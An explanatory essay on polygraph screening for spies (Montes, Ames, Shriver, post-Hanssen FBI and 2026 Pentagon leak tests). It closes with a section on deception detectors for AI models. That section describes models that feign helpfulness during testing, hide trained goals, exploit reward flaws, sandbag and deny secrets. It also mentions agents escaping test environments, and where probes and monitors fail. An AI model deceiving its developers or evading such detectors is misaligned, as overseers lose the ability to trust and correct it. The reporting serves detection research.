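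The quality of the Soviet training is unknown. The laboratory had only five or six specialists for its examinations, and they also developed equipment and were sometimes sent to investigate supposedly paranormal objects. Shapovalov doubts that they could have been very effective at any of this work. The officers' accounts include no figures for how many trained agents took a test or how many passed.

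No one has shown why a particular agent passed. Montes may have felt no guilt, grown used to her lie, or used what the Cubans taught her. Or she may have done nothing special, since many untrained mock spies also passed the older Defense Department test. Without her charts, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

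## Admissions, deterrence and agents who avoided the test

The best argument for polygraph screening rests on what people believe about the machine, so supporters can concede much of the criticism of its accuracy. If people think it will expose a lie, some will confess, some will withdraw and some will never apply. An agency can gain from all three even if the examiner misreads the chart. It is harder to establish whether foreign agents behave the same way.

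### How belief leads to admissions

An applicant who sold a little marijuana as a student and left it off his application form has good reason to keep quiet if he thinks the examiner can't tell. But if he thinks the test will expose him, he may decide that the agency is more likely to forgive the drugs than the lie, and confess. Someone whose secret is too serious to admit can withdraw or not apply at all.

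Even if it can't detect lies, a technique should draw admissions and discourage misconduct as long as people think that it catches most liars and that failing has serious consequences. The National Research Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to a bogus pipeline, an inert device they believe is a real lie detector. It therefore treated the polygraph's usefulness as separate from its validity. The council had heard many anecdotes about confessions but found no direct scientific evidence on how useful the polygraph is.

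A real polygraph may still have one advantage over an inert one, because its chart can help examiners decide whom to press. The Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee's *SECOM Report on Polygraph* (1984) describes a case in which someone at a communications centre with five staff was passing secrets to a foreign service, and investigators could not tell who. Only one of the five tests indicated deception, and the man who had taken it then confessed. An inert machine might have frightened him into confessing, but it could not have singled him out. However, these tests were part of an investigation into a known leak, not screening.

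In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, which advised the Secretary of Defense and the head of US intelligence, reviewed polygraph screening. The American Polygraph Association (1994) reprinted the commission's findings and a separate statement by commission member Anthony Lapham. He thought screening was useful and reasonable, but he asked whether the promise of detection was "an empty threat" and the whole procedure was therefore a trick.

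Lapham's question matters most for people who admit nothing, because a pass without an admission is informative only to the extent that the test is accurate. An admission gives the agency information whether or not the polygraph works.

### What people admit

The commission had no doubt that polygraph sessions bring out important information, and said that an admission in the interview is usually more important than anything on the chart. It also cited a 1991 study by a working group of the intelligence agencies, which found that the polygraph produced damaging information in 70 per cent of the cases where agencies used it.

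The CIA's Office of Medical Services made a bolder claim, telling the commission that full-scope tests allowed it to screen out 50 to 75 per cent of "the most troubled applicants". To calculate that share, the office would need to know how many troubled applicants had got through, and the commission did not explain how the office knew this. The figure also describes troubled applicants, not spies. The office feared that dropping the questions on personal conduct would lead to more dismissals, security breaches and psychiatric problems among staff.

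In 1968 Sullivan heard more modest figures, with about 7 in every 100 applicants rejected because of information from the polygraph. The CIA had designed its test to cover crime, drugs, drinking, blackmail, communism and homosexuality, as well as foreign contacts and the handling of secrets. Some of the rejections the agency then counted as successes may therefore have had nothing to do with security. By 1994 examiners no longer asked about sexual orientation.

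Most admissions concern ordinary misconduct. The Joint Security Commission found that questions about crime and illegal drugs had always produced the most information. In 1993 a former state trooper who had applied to the CIA admitted falsifying evidence in a murder case and went to prison. Sullivan writes that tests of serving CIA staff mainly produced admissions of mishandling secrets or disclosing them without permission. By his account, no CIA employee admitted espionage during a polygraph until 1977, almost thirty years after the agency began testing. The agency had few earlier opportunities to obtain such an admission because it rarely retested its staff until the mid-1970s.

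An agency that values admissions may also reward examiners for getting them. The inspector general of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, reviewed the agency's testing in *Special Review of the NRO Polygraph Program* (2014). Examiners' annual performance plans included an objective based on the number of admissions. The inspectors found a link between those numbers and examiners' ratings on that objective, but no link to bonuses.

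The satellite agency's tests were supposed to cover only counterintelligence, but examiners could open with a broad question about anything that worried the person. Officials reasoned that someone preoccupied with an unrelated secret might respond to the wrong question, and that disclosing the secret first would prevent this. The practice could also uncover serious crimes. The inspectors reviewed 57 cases and found four people who had received access to secrets without a polygraph and admitted viewing child pornography when they were later tested. An agency has good reason to want such admissions, but they do not show that the test finds spies.

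Admissions of other misconduct may be indirectly linked to spying if people who break other rules are more likely to betray secrets, but the evidence from individual cases is mixed. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard in 1983 after he admitted drug use and criminal activity during a polygraph, and he later defected to the Soviet Union. The test may have identified a dangerous man, or the firing may have given him a motive. Glenn Duffie Shriver, whom China paid to apply to the CIA, had no criminal record, only a speeding ticket. A foreign intelligence service can avoid recruiting people who have anything worse to admit.

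### Spies whom the test exposed

The best evidence that screening can stop agents before they are hired comes from the Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee, which collected 49 anonymous cases, mostly from 1980 to 1983. Congress was then considering limits on polygraph testing. The committee wrote that its survey "makes no pretense of objectivity", and it had chosen the cases to show that the polygraph produces admissions.

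The compilers filed 22 of the 49 cases under espionage, but some of these are weak. One concerns an applicant who said a foreign service had tried to recruit her and she had refused. Others are much closer to what applicant screening is meant to find:

- A naturalised citizen had passed a background investigation for a job as a translator. After his test indicated deception, he admitted that a Soviet-bloc service had given him a secret way to receive instructions in the United States, and that it had been in touch since he arrived.
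- Another naturalised citizen, also with a clean background investigation, applied for a clerical post. The test indicated deception about current work for a foreign service and about instructions from one to seek a US government job. The compilers recorded no admission to either.
- A serviceman with access to secret communications applied for a civilian intelligence post. He admitted petty crimes but kept responding to the relevant questions. Officials withdrew his access and opened an investigation, during which he was found dead in his car. They later established that he had been spying for the Soviet Union.

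The serviceman's case is the most persuasive because he had not confessed to espionage and the evidence of it did not depend on the polygraph. The translator appears to have been a pre-recruited agent whom the test caught before he was hired. The clerical applicant may have been another such agent or a false positive. The survey left out agents who passed, so these cases prove that applicant tests can work but do not show how often they do.

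Sharon Scranage and Harold Nicholson were already working for the CIA when they began spying. Camp (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, recounts both cases from published sources. While posted in Ghana, Scranage gave secrets to her lover, a cousin of the country's head of state. A CIA security officer who came to dinner noticed a photograph of the man in her bed. Colleagues recommended a polygraph on that single issue, but the agency decided the photograph was not enough to justify further action.

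Scranage went on spying for another year. In 1985 she took a routine retest, which indicated deception, and she confessed after five days of testing and questioning. Camp, drawing on Sullivan's memoir, credits the confession to an examiner who never raised his voice and built such a good rapport with her that she wanted to tell him. The chart gave the CIA a reason to keep questioning her, but the agency still needed the confession. The rule that all staff must be retested also mattered, because it applied to her whether or not anyone suspected her.

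Nicholson began selling secrets to Russia while he was a senior CIA officer in Malaysia. According to Camp, he repeatedly failed to pass a polygraph, and investigators also had evidence of large unexplained deposits and suspicious meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI arrested him in 1996. Camp does not say which clue came first, so it is unclear how much the polygraph added. Unlike in Scranage's case, investigators had other evidence they could pursue without a confession.

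Both cases support retesting current employees. They are weaker evidence about agents recruited before they were hired, because Camp mentions no polygraph training for either spy, and neither had to pass an applicant test while already working for a foreign intelligence service.

### Spies who stayed away

People avoid tests they expect to fail. Sullivan writes that in the CIA's first year of polygraph testing, when the test was voluntary, more than 100 employees lost their clearances because of what it revealed. Word spread, and few people volunteered after that. Many employees later told him that knowing they would face another test had kept them from misconduct.

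There is less evidence that the threat of a test keeps spies away. The Joint Security Commission cited a 1993 study by the CIA director's counterintelligence centre, which concluded that the polygraph was a significant deterrent to espionage. The commission itself wrote only that screening "arguably" deters people, and listed deterrence among the subjects that still needed research.

According to the 1984 survey, the polygraph had deterred Christopher Boyce from seeking a post at a highly sensitive installation and David Barnett from trying to rejoin the CIA. The survey also reported that Geoffrey Prime, who spied for the Soviet Union inside the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had conceded that a polygraph would have kept him from joining the agency or exposed him there.

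Boyce's case also shows the limits of deterrence. The polygraph may have kept him out of one sensitive workplace, but he did serious damage from another by taking secrets from TRW, an aerospace contractor. An accomplice delivered them to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. Sullivan recalls that the CIA tested contractors' staff only haphazardly until Boyce's arrest in 1977 led it to set up a branch to test them.

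The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General made a similar claim about four Americans who spied in the 1980s: Jonathan Pollard, Glenn Souther, James Hall and Ronald Pelton. It wrote that none of them would have applied for a post that required a counterintelligence-scope polygraph, because all four feared that the test would expose them. Censors removed the text just before this passage, and the remaining text contains no evidence for the claim.

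All four men spied anyway, so even if the inspectors were right, the polygraph affected only where they worked. Souther, a Navy photographer, began passing information to the Soviet Union in 1980. In 1984 he obtained a Top Secret clearance, and he then worked as a reservist with some of the country's most sensitive satellite intelligence. Camp blames a hasty background investigation and mentions no polygraph. Souther's girlfriend compared her interview with the investigators to a job interview at a discount store. He defected in 1986.

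### Kendall Myers and the State Department

The polygraph may have diverted Kendall Myers from the CIA to the State Department. According to the Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison*, Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife Gwendolyn in 1979, then directed him to seek a job at one of the two agencies. He returned to the State Department's training institute, where he had previously taught part-time, received a Top Secret clearance in 1985 and later became a senior analyst in the department's intelligence bureau. As of 1994, according to the Joint Security Commission, the State Department refused to use polygraphs for security screening, even for staff with access to the most closely guarded secrets.

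But Myers did apply to the CIA in 1981, according to Stewart and Burton (2009), who summarise the FBI complaint in *Cuba Friends in High Places*. They do not explain what happened to the application or mention a polygraph. The Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official and Wife Arrested for Serving as Illegal Agents*, which summarises the FBI's affidavit, also does not explain why he ended up at the State Department. He may have feared the CIA's test, or the agency may have turned him down for some other reason.

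Whatever the reason, Myers's career shows that an agency gains little if its polygraph merely sends an agent to a less protected agency. The State Department's intelligence bureau received reports from across the intelligence agencies, including the CIA. When an undercover FBI source asked Myers whether he had given the Cubans information from the CIA, he replied "all the time". Ana Montes had likewise joined an agency that she knew did not test applicants.

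### Glenn Shriver and the CIA

Shriver applied to an agency that did require the test. Chinese intelligence officers befriended him in Shanghai in 2004, when he was a recent graduate, and suggested that he look for work at the State Department or the CIA. According to Washingtonian's *Mole-in-Training*, he took the Foreign Service exam in 2005 and 2006 and failed both times. The officers paid him $10,000 after the first attempt and $20,000 after the second. In June 2007 he applied to the CIA's clandestine service, for which they gave him another $40,000. He attended his final security screening in June 2010 and denied any contact with foreign intelligence. The FBI arrested him a week later.

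Accounts differ on how the CIA found him out. *Washingtonian* describes the final screening as a sham, because officials already knew about his Chinese contacts. One official told the magazine that this information had not come from the normal background investigation. But officials quoted by *The Washington Times* (2010) credited screening by security and counterintelligence staff.

Stein (2017), in *Why the CIA Is Increasingly Worried About China's Moles*, gives the polygraph a larger role. He writes that Shriver became so nervous during the test that he withdrew his application and almost ran from the room. But Stein also reports that investigators looking into Shriver's time in China had begun to suspect him. If so, the test may have confirmed suspicions they already had.

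China sent Shriver to the CIA despite the prospect of a polygraph, which, if Stein is right, eventually frightened him. A foreign service may be willing to take a risk that terrifies its agent, who could go to prison.

### Whether deterrence lasts

A foreign service has to weigh what an agent could learn at each agency against the risk of losing the agent. Suppose an undetected agent is worth 10 to the service inside the CIA and 6 inside an agency that does not use the polygraph. For simplicity, suppose the second agency would never catch the agent. If the service thinks the chance of exposure at the CIA is 30 per cent, and exposure there would mean a loss of 10, sending the agent to the CIA is worth 4 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). That is less than 6, so the service would choose the agency that does not use the polygraph.

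That choice could reverse if the service trains the agent and comes to believe that the risk is only 10 per cent, which makes the CIA worth 8. It could also reverse if exposure would do the service less harm. An applicant like Shriver has no secrets to hand over yet, and the service has spent little money and time on him. If losing him counts as a loss of 2 instead of 10, the CIA is worth 6.4 even at a 30 per cent risk. Deterrence is therefore likely to work better on a service that fears losing a productive agent to a retest than on one that is trying out a new recruit.

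This calculation depends on the risk that the service perceives, and the service can learn from experience. It knows which of its agents have taken the test and how many passed, while the agency knows only about those it has caught. If Cuba's double agents passed one CIA test after another, Cuban intelligence had good reason to stop fearing the polygraph years before the Americans learned what had happened. Experience can also raise the perceived risk, as when the KGB took up polygraph training after the test had exposed East German agents.

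The National Research Council expected evidence of low validity to undercut the polygraph's usefulness in the long run. Sullivan, who still believes in the test, thinks something similar has already happened at the CIA, where the polygraph lost credibility and became less effective as false positives and complaints increased.

This loss of belief need not affect everyone equally. Someone hiding past drug use has no foreign service to tell him how other people fared, so he may keep confessing long after spies have stopped worrying. An agency could then collect as many admissions as ever while deterring hardly any trained agents, and it would not be able to see the change in its admission figures.

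An agency also cannot easily preserve fear of the polygraph by overstating its accuracy. The National Research Council acknowledged that people who overestimate the test might be more likely to confess and less likely to spy. But the council worried more that security officials, who take the test themselves, would come to overestimate it too.

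## What agencies did with passed tests and with the 2003 review

A spy who passes a polygraph keeps his access to secrets, and the pass can make others less likely to look for him. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the test may lead officials to relax other precautions and divert money from better uses to polygraphs. The best-documented example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed two tests while selling secrets to the Soviet Union.

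Ames joined the CIA full-time in 1962 and began spying in April 1985, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), so he had no espionage to hide when he passed the CIA's entrance polygraph. His case is evidence of how a passed test can affect an investigation, but not of how an agent recruited before being hired would do on an applicant test.

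### Ames's test in 1986

On 2 May 1986, shortly before a posting to Rome, Ames took a routine polygraph, his first since 1976. He later said he had been "very anxious and tremendously worried", and that he might not have started spying if he had known the test was coming.

The examiner asked about contacts with foreign intelligence services, leaks of secrets and financial irresponsibility. Ames's chart indicated deception when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, meaning asked him to work for it. Ames explained that everyone at the CIA worried about the Soviets. When the examiner asked more questions, Ames added that his job involved pitching foreigners, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that someone might pitch him in Rome. The examiner concluded that Ames had voiced his worries, ran the questions again and passed him, describing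 him as "bright [and] direct". Supervisors agreed with the decision.

The explanation was plausible because an officer who recruits spies for a living has innocent reasons to react to a question about recruitment. The polygraph chart could not show whether those reasons caused the reaction.

It is unclear how strong the warning was. The Senate committee's narrative describes Ames's responses about being pitched as consistently deceptive, but its conclusions mention only a "slight reaction". When the FBI examined the charts in June 1993, it also found significant signs of deception on the questions about leaking secrets, which the CIA had not followed up. By then the FBI was investigating Ames intensively, so its examiners may have been more inclined to see deception.

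Several current and former examiners told the CIA's inspector general that the charts had not been misread. In their view, the examiners in 1986 and 1991 were too friendly, so Ames did not fear detection and his responses were meaningless. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the FBI's reading of the 1986 charts or with Ames's own account of his anxiety. It is also an awkward defence of the polygraph, because if a friendly examiner can invalidate a test without anyone noticing, an agency can't tell which of its other passes are invalid.

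### The 1991 test and the hunt for the spy

By late 1986 the CIA knew it had lost most of its Soviet agents, but not why. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no record of a mortgage and made three large cash or currency transactions. Investigators wanted to give him a polygraph but waited for his next routine test, due in 1991, so he would not realise they suspected him.

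Ames took the polygraph on 12 April 1991, the same day that security staff completed a new background investigation. One colleague had told them he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, but then took it back. Others described spending that a government salary could not explain. The polygraph examiner had none of this information. The examiner and a supervisor knew of some question about Ames's wealth, but neither recalled seeing the memorandum that set out the evidence.

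Ames brought up his finances himself before the recorded test, saying that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law and that he had made some profitable investments. The examiner then asked whether he was concealing any financial difficulties, and his "no" showed no sign of deception. The question was poorly suited to detecting unexplained wealth. Ames had prepared a notarised letter to make his house look like a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him about it.

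Ames showed no reaction to the question about working for a foreign intelligence service. But the chart indicated deception when the examiner asked about concealed contacts with foreigners, and continued to through several hours of testing. The examiner recorded the test as incomplete. Four days later Ames returned and passed every question with a different examiner, who noted that he was responding much less strongly overall. The first examiner wrote that he or she did not think Ames was a spy, but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

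Ames's pass on the polygraph made the investigators less suspicious. They thought the polygraph and the background investigation together gave him "a clean bill of health", and he kept his clearance and his job in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well off. Investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn because of all three results.

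A new joint CIA and FBI unit had drawn up a list of 198 employees who had known about the betrayed cases, and it gave priority to 29 of them, including Ames. The unit decided to polygraph everyone on the full list who still worked for the CIA and had not taken a test since 1985. This exempted Ames, who had taken two tests since then.

The unit returned to Ames's finances in spring 1992, after a pause of about six months. The polygraph was one of several causes of the pause. By August the unit had matched his bank deposits with his meetings with a Soviet official, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Other failures delayed the case longer than this pause did. For years the CIA assigned a single investigator to the case, and he left the lead on Ames for a two-month training course and then for other inquiries. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA could have obtained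 Ames's bank records in 1989 under the legal power it eventually used in 1992.

Poor polygraph results may have misdirected the same hunt. In 1988 the investigator spent a year on another employee, who had repeatedly struggled with routine tests and was spending far more than a CIA salary. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. A tip about the spending had prompted the inquiry, so the polygraph history was at most part of the reason for it. The CIA nevertheless removed this employee from sensitive operations while Ames continued to work on them.

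Ames said that passing the polygraph in 1986 gave him confidence and reduced his anxiety. The KGB had not trained him to beat the test and had told him only to relax.

The senators wanted the CIA to give tests at random intervals with little notice, and to plan carefully before testing a suspect. But they also called for a fundamental re-evaluation of the polygraph and said the CIA would have to rely far more on other checks. If an employee in a very sensitive job kept showing deception without admitting anything, they wanted the agency to investigate further and, if the investigation was inconclusive, to be free to move the person to less sensitive work without prejudice.

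### Whether a pass protected agents recruited before they were hired

There is no public evidence that a pass protected a pre-recruited agent in this way. After Ana Montes passed in March 1994, the DIA still looked into a colleague's suspicions about her in 1996 and reinvestigated her on schedule. Both inquiries failed to expose her, but the published parts of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's review do not link those failures to the polygraph. Censors removed much of the passage about her test, so a link remains possible.

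The inspectors described one way a pass could help a pre-recruited agent. The CIA could give an applicant with "clean" polygraph charts temporary access to secrets before finishing the background investigation, so an agent who beat the test could start work with that check incomplete. Agencies can make the same mistake without a polygraph. The DIA gave Montes access to its most sensitive material in February 1986, four months before her background investigation ended, when she had taken no polygraph test.

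### The Energy Department changes its mind

In its 2003 review, the National Research Council told the Energy Department that polygraph screening of its staff left it with "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal staff and missing too many spies. It added that the tests might damage morale at the nuclear weapons laboratories and drive away people with rare skills.

Congress had ordered the department to take the review into account when it wrote new polygraph rules. In April 2003 the department nevertheless proposed to keep its existing rules. It accepted that the test was far from perfect, but argued that abandoning it would remove a way to identify some people who should not have access to secrets.

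Even a weak test will catch some spies, so that argument is sound, but it leaves out the harm done in catching them, which was the main point of the review. In September 2003 the department's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told a Senate committee that the department planned to cut the number of people facing mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. In October 2006 it went further and began to require a specific cause for testing someone.

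### The FBI after Robert Hanssen

The FBI moved in the opposite direction. Robert Hanssen joined the bureau in 1976 and first spied for the Soviet Union in 1979, so he was not recruited before he was hired either. The FBI never gave him a polygraph while he was spying. It began testing applicants only in 1994 and did not routinely test serving agents.

Within weeks of arresting Hanssen in February 2001, the FBI ordered polygraph tests for about 500 employees with access to its most sensitive information. In 1999 it had been the only one of 13 agencies on a federal security forum not to sign an agreement on common polygraph standards, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. In 2002 it joined the programme of outside inspections of examiners that the other agencies had already accepted.

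Federal agencies judge the quality of a polygraph programme by inspecting it every two years. Certified examiners review 50 to 100 recent tests and measure the programme against 118 criteria. They check, for example, that the questions suited the test format and that the charts supported the verdict. An inspection can expose careless work, and might have raised questions about Ames's test in 1986. But it can't reveal a spy whose charts looked truthful, because the inspectors don't know who was lying.

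The case for more testing was stronger at the FBI than at the CIA, because Hanssen had never taken a polygraph test. A routine test might have frightened him or produced an admission, but the 2003 committee thought that even three tests would most likely have missed him. The bureau's search for the spy had also gone wrong in ways that wider testing would not obviously have fixed. A Justice Department review found that the FBI had concentrated on a suspect at the CIA and "lost a measure of objectivity", according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

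### What the inspectors wanted after Montes

The Defense Department's inspectors published their review of the Montes case in June 2005. Although they wrote that she had beaten the polygraph, they recommended more use of it. They wanted the DIA to give a counterintelligence-scope test to applicants for every post that required Top Secret access.

Officials gave the inspectors mostly practical reasons. The head of the DIA's polygraph branch said it is far easier not to hire people with security problems than to fire them. He added that background investigators learn from an early test what to look into, which shortens their work. CIA officials also thought the test saved time and money, and that new employees learned from it what behaviour to avoid. These are reasonable arguments for using a test that leads people to make admissions, but they don't apply to an applicant whom a foreign service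 has trained to admit nothing.

The DIA's director agreed with the recommendation in principle, but the under secretary of defense for intelligence warned that testing more people before they started work could create a backlog, delay new recruits and take examiners away from other duties. The DIA's polygraph branch was expanding to 20 examiners and 11 examination rooms.

The inspectors also wanted every Defense Department examiner to take a course on countermeasures within a year of qualifying, with refresher training at least every two years. The under secretary replied that a new chapter of the federal examiners' handbook would require examiners to complete 40 hours of such training and to use the detection devices sold by the three main polygraph manufacturers.

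The inspectors asked polygraph programmes to report every confirmed use of countermeasures to the Defense Department's polygraph school. These reports could help examiners recognise clumsy attempts, but they would leave out every attempt that examiners missed. They would therefore be a poor guide to whether the new training was helping examiners catch the people who mattered most.

The inspectors' third proposal was that all the department's polygraph programmes digitise the charts from counterintelligence-scope tests and keep them for at least 35 years. The under secretary agreed. Until then, a Defense Department regulation had called for destroying polygraph results within three months of the end of an investigation.

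### Whether a failure calls for more tests

An agency that responds to a missed spy by testing more often needs a reason to think the next test will catch what the last one missed. There was one such reason to test DIA applicants. Montes knew in 1985 that the agency would not test her, so an applicant test might have deterred her from applying. Her pass in 1994 does not prove that she would have passed in 1985, although she had probably already had Cuban training by then. The inspectors supported their proposal with the opinions of polygraph officials and the CIA medical office's figure for troubled applicants, but gave no estimate of how many spies a test stops.

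Keeping the charts is easier to justify because they would be useful even if the polygraph were worthless. The FBI could re-examine Ames's 1986 charts seven years later only because the CIA still had them. If agencies kept the charts of every employee later exposed as a spy, they could mix them with those of loyal staff and ask examiners to score them all without knowing whose they were. The estimated miss rate would be rough because the sample would include few spies, but it would be based on actual spies rather than students who staged a theft for an experiment.

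The inspectors' own findings also suggest that other reforms mattered more. They found at least 11 examples of management indifference that had impeded the sharing of counterespionage information, and they found personal rivalries between agencies. They concluded that the reluctance to share vital information had allowed Montes to go on spying for years. The FBI already knew things about the unidentified Cuban agent that the DIA would not have learned from another polygraph. The inspectors judged the DIA badly short of skilled counterintelligence investigators.

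### Present rules and the search for leakers

The federal government withdrew its general guidance on polygraph testing in 1995, leaving no single set of rules. In 2006 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General described the remaining rules as "a patchwork" of presidential orders, regulations and court decisions. By then 24 federal agencies had polygraph programmes, with about 600 examiners in total.

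The director of national intelligence now sets common rules for security screening, most recently in the 2020 directive. Separate national guidelines on security clearances, in force since 2017, forbid officials from taking adverse action solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts. This gives loyal people some protection from false positives but does not address spies who pass the test.

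The most visible recent disputes concern leaks to journalists. In March 2025 the chief of staff to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation into "recent unauthorized disclosures" that could include polygraphs. It was the latest of several such inquiries in the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation that could include polygraphs* (2025). By October the department planned to require a nondisclosure agreement from everyone in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers. It also planned random polygraphs for people at its headquarters, including many top officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025).

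In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff. They asked officers and civilian staff whether they had given journalists classified information, including details of munitions stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited *The New York Times*. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the US military's highest-ranking officials had to take the test. O'Neill, the former CIA officer, called the tests "more theater than fact". A Pentagon spokesman declined to discuss internal investigations.

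A leak inquiry suits the polygraph better than ordinary screening does, because the examiner can ask about a known disclosure and the leaker may be one of a fairly small group of people who had the information. Suppose one of the 50 people tested was the source, and the test had an accuracy index of 0.90 and used the strict threshold from the National Research Council's example. The leaker would fail four times out of five, but about eight innocent people would fail too. If the source was someone outside the group, about eight of the 50 would still fail, and investigators could spend months on people who had leaked nothing.

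With the lenient threshold, hardly any innocent people would fail, but the leaker would pass four times out of five. Investigators who treated that pass as clearance would repeat the CIA's mistake with Ames.

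## Lie detectors for AI models

An AI language model might also hide some of its aims from the people testing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a model that pretends to be helpful throughout testing and works against its developers once it is in use. Its test answers would look like an honest model's, so developers would learn as little from them as an agency would from interviewing a well-prepared applicant who is already a spy. Developers therefore want a detector that does not depend only on what the model writes.

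Developers usually monitor a model by having a second model read its output, often including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues point out in *Telling FIBS* (2026) that powerful monitors are expensive to run and that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from closed test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people.

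### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It passes these numbers through many layers of calculation to predict the next token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, from the numbers these layers produce.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best-known probes in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build a probe of this kind:

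1. Collect pairs of examples. The researchers take a simple fact, such as the blue whale being the largest mammal, and give it to the model twice as the model's own answer. The instructions tell the model to pretend to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other.
2. Record the numbers at one layer for each token of the answer. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe can't simply learn whether the sentence turns out to be true.
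3. Fit a classifier that separates the two sets of recordings.
4. Choose a threshold. Researchers often run the probe on ordinary, harmless conversations and pick the score that only 1 per cent of them exceed.

If the numbers recorded for a token are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the probe gives that token the score

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Fitting finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that best separate the examples. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

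In the first step, the researchers supply the same words both times and change only the instruction, so the model never decides to lie. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart, and its designers hope that real deception produces a similar difference.

### Detectors that ask a follow-up question

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, let the model answer and then ask whether it lied in its last message. Their probe reads the model's internal activity as it replies yes or no. They trained the probe on conversations about which country a city is in, in which they instructed the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it. Because the probe reads the activity behind the reply, it can in principle catch a model that lies and then denies lying.

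Hollinsworth and colleagues write the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that affects both scores equally, so it serves a similar purpose to the polygraph's comparison question.

An older detector, which Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2023, uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. A classifier checks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes over no. The detector needs the probabilities the model assigns to each reply, but not the activity in the model's inner layers.

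The wording of a follow-up question can matter, as it does in a polygraph test. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried questions ranging from "Did you take any actions misaligned to the user's intent?" to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" In one set of long computing tasks, the vaguer questions produced false positives, so they used the most specific one, which was possible because they knew what kind of misconduct they had planted.

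### Results on lies told on instruction

AI researchers use the same accuracy index as the 2003 polygraph review but call it AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe scored above 0.96 in several settings, including one where a model posing as a share-trading program conceals insider trading. On a set of role-playing scenarios, the probe appeared to catch 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

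Probes of this kind do much worse on some other lies. Natarajan and colleagues tested one on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using ten sets of honest and deceptive answers, and its index averaged 0.689. On one set, in which situational pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew, the index was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in performance. Choosing the best wording for each set of answers raised the average index to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. A developer would need to know in advance what kind of deception to look for.

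In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained whole models to say whether they had lied. The index rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the models without retraining. Detectors trained on other lies almost always missed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it about the lies.

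Cooney and colleagues also found that all four lie detectors they tested worked better on more capable models. They ran the detectors on 31 models, which they had told to lie in answer to trivia questions. The result is encouraging for developers, although it concerns only lies that the researchers had asked for.

A contest in July 2026 had similarly mixed results. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, 19 teams submitted detectors for lies by three families of models. On the harder of the two public test sets, the organisers' own probes mostly did little better than guessing. The best entry averaged about 0.97 over both sets.

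EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, built its entry mainly around a second model that answered each question itself and then checked the first model's claims. That works for false statements about the world, but it would not help with a model that denies having a secret goal, because the second model could not check the denial.

### Models that researchers trained to keep a secret

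Marks and colleagues came closer to the case developers worry about in a 2025 experiment. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal and refuse to admit it. The goal was to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. They used the model in an auditing game, in which investigators try to discover a secret that others have planted. Cooney and colleagues regard the experiment as one of the best demonstrations that a model has really taken on a planted goal, because the model also exploited flaws that its training had not covered.

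Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with seven kinds of secret. Models with one kind treated every user as a woman. They used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked about it. Others invented academic references or deliberately failed mathematics questions posed in English.

The researchers asked each model about its secret and about things it was not hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies flagged and honest answers passed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the median results, compared with results for lies told on instruction:

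| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | Accuracy index, instructed lies | Accuracy index, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
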